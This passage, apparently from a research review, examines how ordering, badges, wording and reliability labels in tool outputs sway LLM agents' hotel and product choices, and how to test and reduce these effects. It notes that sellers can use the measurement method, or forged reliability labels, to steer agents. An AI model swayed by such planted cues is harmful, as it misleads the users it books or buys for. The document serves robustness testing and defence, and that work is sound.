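VALIGN reduced the share of decisions that changed after reframing from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral 7B. The Llama result is below the roughly 20% of decisions that changed when the unmodified model was given a plain paraphrase, so VALIGN probably makes this model more consistent in general, beyond removing the effect of framing. More consistent decisions aren't necessarily better, since a model that always picked option A would be perfectly consistent.

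The dilemmas involved no tools, so it is unknown whether VALIGN would help an agent that reads "10% of the price lost" in a hotel record. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

### Shuffling a list or averaging over its orders

Tool designers can reduce some effects without changing the model. They can add a total or search limit that an output leaves out, but complete outputs can steer agents too.

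The simplest remedy for position effects is to shuffle the list before each call, so that no hotel is always first. But each choice still depends on position as much as before, and the hotel that benefits is now selected at random.

A developer can protect the individual traveller by asking the model to choose several times from differently ordered lists and taking the most frequent choice. If the model always picks the first of three hotels, and each hotel is listed first once, the result is a tie, which shows that the model has no real preference. Each order requires another model call. A list of n items has n! orders, but n rotations are enough to put every item in every position once.

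| Items in the list | Calls for every order | Calls for rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 8 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 20 |

Rotations keep most items next to the same neighbours, so they don't cancel every effect of order. This may not matter much in practice, because Blankenstein and colleagues used rotations to measure bias in tool choice and got very similar results with random orders.

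Using only rotations still takes a lot of compute, because the model has to read the whole list each time. With 20 records of 100 tokens each, a single call reads 2,000 tokens, and one call for each of the 20 rotations brings the total to 40,000. An agent that chooses from three eight-item lists in sequence needs 24 calls instead of 3 if it settles each choice before moving on. Repeating the whole task for every combination of rotations would take 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 runs, and would be unworkable if the agent makes bookings along the way.

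Averaging over orders does nothing about badges, wording or misleading numbers that stay attached to an item, and shuffling can do harm when the original order is informative. If a search engine has put the best matches first, an agent that opens only two results will read worse ones after a shuffle. Shuffling only items with nearly equal relevance scores is therefore safer. Averaging over orders seems to be untested as a remedy for tool-using agents. Stable-RAG is an alternative that could in principle take less computation, since it runs through the 120 orders during training and needs only one call afterwards.

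### Sorting by the user's criterion

If the traveller asked for the cheapest suitable hotel, the tool can sort by price and state the sort order in the header. The order then reflects something the traveller cares about, and a hotel can't buy the top place. A model that favours the top of the list will tend to make the right choice, even though it is still biased.

Sorting by the user's criterion doesn't work for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third record in Allouah and colleagues' JSON list, so sorting by price would have steered it towards the third-cheapest product. Sorting can also give one criterion too much weight. If the traveller wants a low price and a short walk, a list sorted by price favours Cais, the cheapest hotel but the furthest from the station. No experiment seems to have compared sorting by a user's stated criterion with an arbitrary order in tool-using agents.

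### Filtering for relevance and then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues tested a remedy for bias between tools that do the same job. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the list of tools and returns every one that can handle the request, and a program then picks one of these at random. This takes one extra model call, however long the list is. Among the tools the model returns, neither position nor an attractive description can affect the choice.

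In 1,000 test requests, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of all suitable tools. GPT-4.1 mini spread its picks much more evenly, although one weather service still got less than its share, perhaps because the model had trouble using it.

The filter can still be biased. When exactly two tools were suitable, it kept both in only 54% of cases, and the published figures imply that it dropped one in the other 46%. If it dropped the same tool every time, that tool would get 27% of the calls instead of 50%. The filter also relies on descriptions written by the tools' providers. In Wang's tests, praise led small models to pick tools whose limits were too low for the task, so a filter that uses a small model might keep such tools.

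Random choice also makes sense only when the remaining options are equally good for the user. A traveller who asks for a hotel under €140 still cares which one the agent picks. For purchases, the agent should compare prices, ratings and distances first, and choose at random only to break ties.

### Labelling sources and reliability

A tool can also label its results by reliability. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to take the labels into account. The average adoption rate was 70.3% with a "Low" label and 74.9% with a "High" one. Without labels or the instruction, it was 75.4%.

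The 4.6-point difference between "Low" and "High" is the best estimate of the label's own effect, because the unlabelled condition also lacked the instruction. The difference is small, though it went in the expected direction for every model. Numerical ratings had even less effect, with adoption rates of 71.5% at 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. The named source hardly mattered, with adoption at 72.4% for Wikipedia and 71.1% for X. As with training, the effects may be small partly because the agent had no better source to turn to. A label might have more effect when a reliable result and a doubtful one disagree.

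Labels can also be wrong or forged. Four of the six models adopted false results 1.5 to 2.4 points more often with a "High" label than with no label. A seller can write "High reliability" in its own listing, so the label has to come from software that sellers can't edit, and it should appear in a field separate from their text.

Naming the source can introduce a separate bias. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examines how web-search agents favour certain sources, even when the items satisfy the request equally well. It isolates the effect by swapping the displayed source names while keeping the content the same. A hotel search that names the booking site behind each offer could therefore shift bookings towards the sites the model prefers.

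## How can an agent's robustness to presentation be tested?

A developer can't tell whether one of these remedies worked by comparing one run before it with one run after. A useful test starts with a single decision that software can record, such as which hotel the agent books in Porto.

A test should record the agent's action as its decision, not the wording of its answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Across these 1,140 runs, final answers to the same task matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. Comparing the answers as text would therefore count almost every repeat as a change.

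### Writing the two versions

The tester lists the facts about the three hotels, then writes two tool outputs that contain all of them and differ in one respect, such as the wording of the refund rule. If the second output also adds a badge, the tester can't tell which change affected the booking. Unless the test is about order, each hotel should also appear equally often in each position in both versions.

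Someone who didn't write the two versions should check that they mean the same thing. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested language models that judge whether an agent broke a written safety policy. They reworded the policy without changing what it required, and three people compared each pair of versions on six points, including how strict the rule was and which exceptions it allowed. For a hotel search, it may be enough to check whether a reader could derive each version from the other.

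As with training, some pairs should call for different decisions, so that an agent can't pass by ignoring what it reads. Weng and colleagues tested this by switching between a strict and a lenient policy. The switch changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always in the expected direction, so the models were reading the policy. A hotel test could raise Brisa's price above the traveller's €140 limit and check that the agent no longer books it.

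The choices in a test should range from near-ties to ones with a clear winner. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often eleven models changed an answer when a user pushed back, and found that the pushback had a several times larger effect when a model had been close to undecided. A test of only near-ties would therefore probably exaggerate how often presentation matters in ordinary use.

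### Separating the effect from noise

A model can make different decisions on the same input, even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two temperature-zero runs of Qwen3-32B on one programming task that were identical for 93 tokens and then led to different solutions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models that compared pairs of answers changed about 14% of their verdicts when asked again.

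The tester therefore has to repeat identical inputs as well. Weng and colleagues define an excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = disagreement between the two versions − disagreement between identical repeats

In an invented example, a tester runs 200 hotel searches, each twice with the original list and twice with the list reversed. The agent's choice differs between the two original-order runs in 20 searches (10%) and between the two reversed-order runs in 28 (14%), an average of 12%. It differs between an original-order run and a reversed-order run in 46 searches (23%). The excess flip rate is therefore 23 − 12 = 11 percentage points. Without the repeated runs, the tester would have attributed all 23 percentage points to list order.

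Weng and colleagues decided in advance that an excess above 5 points would matter in practice. Rewordings that kept the meaning produced an excess of up to 9.1 points in four small models and none in the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

They repeated only the original version, which is reasonable at temperature zero but risky for an agent whose choices vary a lot. Suppose an agent picks between two hotels at random with the original output and always books Alba with the new one. Two original runs disagree half the time, and so do an original run and a new one, so the excess disagreement is zero even though Alba's share has risen from 50% to 100%. Repeats of the new version never disagree, so averaging the disagreement rates for the two sets of repeats gives a baseline of 25% and an excess of 25 percentage points. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses this kind of average in a study that varied the instructions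 given to a model that judges answers.

Even with both baselines, the excess flip rate can make a large effect look small. If p and q are the probabilities of booking Alba rather than Brisa under the two versions, the expected excess is

(p − q)²

If Alba's share rises from 40% to 60% in every search, the excess is only 4 points. A tester should therefore report how the shares moved as well as the excess. The changes in share also show which hotel gained.

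### How an even split can hide a bias

Counterbalancing can hide an order effect if the tester looks only at the totals. Suppose an agent always books the first of two hotels, and a tester runs it 50 times with Alba first and 50 times with Brisa first. Each hotel gets 50% of the bookings, about the same split as an agent that picks at random would produce. The difference appears only when the tester separates the results by order. Alba gets 100% of the bookings when it is first and 0% when it is second, whereas an agent picking at random would book it about half the time in either position.

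Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tested 18 dilemmas about values. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs, and again in all 20 runs after the experimenters swapped the labels. Averaged over both label orders, the model chose each option 50% of the time, which looks like a balanced view of the dilemma even though it answered "B" every time.

Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model's usual letter stays the same after the swap. For Claude Opus 4.8, this happened on 61% of the dilemmas in Anthropic's command-line program, 39% through the API and 22% with reasoning switched on. A model that answered at random would keep the same letter about 34% of the time, so only the 61% figure is good evidence of a fixed habit.

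Models often choose by position when they compare texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between pairs of texts such as product descriptions and film summaries. The share of pairs decided by position ranged from 8% to 84% across runs, with a median of 40%.

For longer lists, Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotate the options and show that

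unevenness = flip rate × positional skew

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the positions' shares of all choices. The flip rate here is the fraction of questions on which the chosen option changes at least once during the rotation, and the positional skew is the same standard deviation calculated for those questions alone. In an invented example, an agent with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.1 has the same unevenness, 0.04, as one with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.4. The first agent's choice changes on many questions without strongly favouring any position, while the second agent's choice changes on few questions, but on those it almost always picks the same position.

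The two agents need different remedies. In tests of 41 models on multiple-choice questions, Ok and colleagues found that correcting for a model's favourite letters mainly reduced the skew. Combining the answers a model gave with the options in one order and in reverse removed about a third of the flips, but partly because the combined answer was the same wrong option in every order. A test should therefore report accuracy as well as stability wherever a right answer exists.

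### Putting a price on a cue

Even with counterbalancing, a test that uses two equal products can't distinguish between very strong cues. If an agent already picks the product with a badge 100% of the time, a badge that is ten times as persuasive can't raise that rate.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) avoid this ceiling by making the product with the cue more expensive until the agent gives it up. If S(g) is the share of choices that go to this product when it costs g per cent more than its rival, then

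price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½

The experiment used pairs of headphones or coffee machines with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one product. It then raised that product's price in steps, from 0% to 26% above the other's. Each pair had 24 trials at each step, divided equally among the four combinations of which product had the added sentence and which came first. The model had to recommend one of the two by answering "Left" or "Right".

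The share rarely falls to exactly one half at one of the tested prices, so the researchers draw a straight line between the two nearest points. Suppose the share is 0.62 at a premium of 8% and 0.44 at 12%. The price-equivalent is then

8 + (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.62 − 0.44) × (12 − 8) = 10.7%

For headphones that cost €130, the sentence is worth about €14.

The main audit ran 113,472 trials on seven models. It tested GPT-4o on the full set of cues, and the table gives some of those results.

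| Sentence added | Chosen at equal price, headphones | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Only a few are left | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| It has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Experts recommend it | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
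| #1 best seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |

In six of the cue conditions for headphones, five of which are in the table, agents chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The price-equivalents of these cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Even the serial number, which is no reason to buy headphones, almost always determined which of two otherwise equal products agents chose.

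The effect of the stronger cues also depended on their content. A recommendation from audio experts had an effect of 19.8% for headphones but only 1.9% for a coffee machine.

### Why the rankings can reverse

In the last row of the table, the rival product carried the sentence "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which frames the same return rate as a loss. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the gain wording less often than it chose the product that was running out, but it kept choosing the gain wording up to a premium fourteen times as large. For headphones, GPT-4o accepted no measurable premium for other rewordings. It treated "25% of shoppers" like "1 in 4 shoppers", and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 like one of 9.6 out of 10.

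The reversal is possible because a price-equivalent combines two things:

price-equivalent = pull of the cue / sensitivity to price

GPT-4o was about a tenth as sensitive to price in the gain and loss condition as it was when choosing between products without cues. The wording therefore seems to have reduced the weight GPT-4o gave to price, as well as making the product more attractive. A logit with one fixed price coefficient, like the one fitted to the ACES purchases, could not represent this change in sensitivity.

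Differences in price sensitivity also make it hard to compare models. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more expensive one 1% of the time, but the small model Nova Micro did so 44% of the time. Nova Micro also kept choosing the product with the gain wording at more than double the price, which reflects its indifference to price more than the effect of the wording. Among the models that responded to price, the gain wording offset a price difference of between 0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 22.3% for GPT-4o.

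The same method can measure the effect of list position as a price difference. Buecheler and colleagues offered two identical products without cues and raised the price of the first. Being listed first offset a price increase of 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. For Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, it offset an increase of at least 80%.

Most of these figures are much smaller than those from ACES, where a place in the top row offset about a doubling of the price for some models. Both the models and the products differ. When two products are identical, only their prices are left to compare, so even a small discount can decide the choice. On a page of eight different products, a small discount is one of many differences. A price-equivalent measured on matched pairs may therefore understate what a position is worth in a real shop.

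### Jev and the limits of the audit

Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. Four cues won every choice at equal price, but their price-equivalents for headphones ranged from 1.5% to 16.6%. Equal-price tests can therefore hit a ceiling even with models that don't write text. Most cues had only a weak effect on Jev. The expert recommendation was worth 1.5% and the gain wording was worth nothing, while the strongest best-seller claim was worth 15.4%.

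That last figure doesn't show how much the order of the products mattered. Jev still preferred the best seller at a premium of 26% when it came first, but gave it up at 4.2% when it came second. The zero for the gain wording also needs careful interpretation, because at equal price Jev took the first product every time, which would produce a 50% share even if the wording had some effect. The results by position suggest that the effect was small, since the first product kept its lead up to a premium of 1.4% with the gain wording, compared with 1.0% when neither product had a cue.

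The most relevant result for tool designers is that the price-equivalent of the weaker best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when Jev received the same headphones as a structured object instead of a text prompt. A price-equivalent measured in one format may therefore not hold in another.

The percentages are rough. Each category had only six pairs of products, and for GPT-4o the weaker best-seller claim was worth 10% on one pair of headphones and more than 26% on another. Rephrasing the question changed the price of the strongest cues by up to about 8 percentage points. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, are old, and none had to search, open pages or read reviews.

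Buecheler and colleagues also don't claim to measure irrationality. A recommendation from experts may be worth paying for, and a price-equivalent doesn't show how much of the 19.8% is justified. Sellers can use the method just as well, to find the sentence that earns the highest premium. When the researchers used it to choose among nine cues for each of five pairs, the chosen cues were worth 13.3 points more than the average cue.

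### Testing an agent that people use

An agent that books hotels takes many steps, and a changed output at one step can alter everything after it. In Yagubyan's runs, 60% of the first differences between repeats appeared in the first two steps. A tester should record both where two runs first diverge and whether they reach the same final state, because an early difference may not change the result, as in the customer service tasks where agents read the same orders in a different sequence. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares only the final state of the system, such as whether a meeting is booked.

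The consequences for the user depend on what the user wants. Suppose the traveller would pay €10 more per night for an extra 0.3 of guest rating and doesn't mind the walk. Compared with Alba, Brisa is then worth €10 more and costs €8 more, while Cais is worth €10 less and costs €9 less, so Brisa is better value than Cais by €3 a night. If reversing the list moves 20% of all bookings from Brisa to Cais, travellers lose an average of 60 cents a night, but Brisa loses 20 bookings in every hundred the agent makes. A tester who counts only changed decisions can't distinguish this case, which does travellers little harm, from one in which the agent books a hotel they would hate.

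The test should also run on the product that people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, points out that results from an API describe only the API. For example, Won and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 looked far more biased in the command-line program than through the API. The test also has to match the product's reasoning effort, because Wadi and Ma found position effects on purchases mainly at low effort.

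Some evaluators already publish related tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, ran 15 models on customer service and general assistant tasks and maintain a public dashboard of the results. They repeated each task five times, and in a separate condition changed the format of the tools and their responses, for example by reordering fields or changing how dates are written. The score is

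environment robustness = success rate with changed formats / success rate with original formats

with a maximum of 1. Most models scored close to the maximum, but that doesn't show that presentation left their choices alone. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks in the original format. If the new format makes it fail ten of those and succeed on ten others, it still scores 1, although 20 outcomes changed. An agent that switches between two acceptable hotels also counts as successful both times.

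Other tools for such tests include *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which has a separate category for changes to tool outputs, and ABxLab, which the MIT Media Lab has released as an open benchmark with its page-editing proxy. No developer appears to publish excess flip rates or price-equivalents for its own agents.

Testers have to keep the pairs and rerun them after every model update. Rabanser and colleagues recommend making such checks part of the release process, since an update can change an agent's reliability without changing its accuracy. An update can also distort the results of a test that is still running. Buecheler and colleagues accessed GPT-4o through a name that OpenAI can redirect to a newer version at any time. A switch between two cues would have looked like a difference between the cues. They checked the dates and found that all the GPT-4o trials with cues on headphones had run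 on a single day. A safer design alternates the two presentations throughout the test, so that an unannounced update affects both equally.
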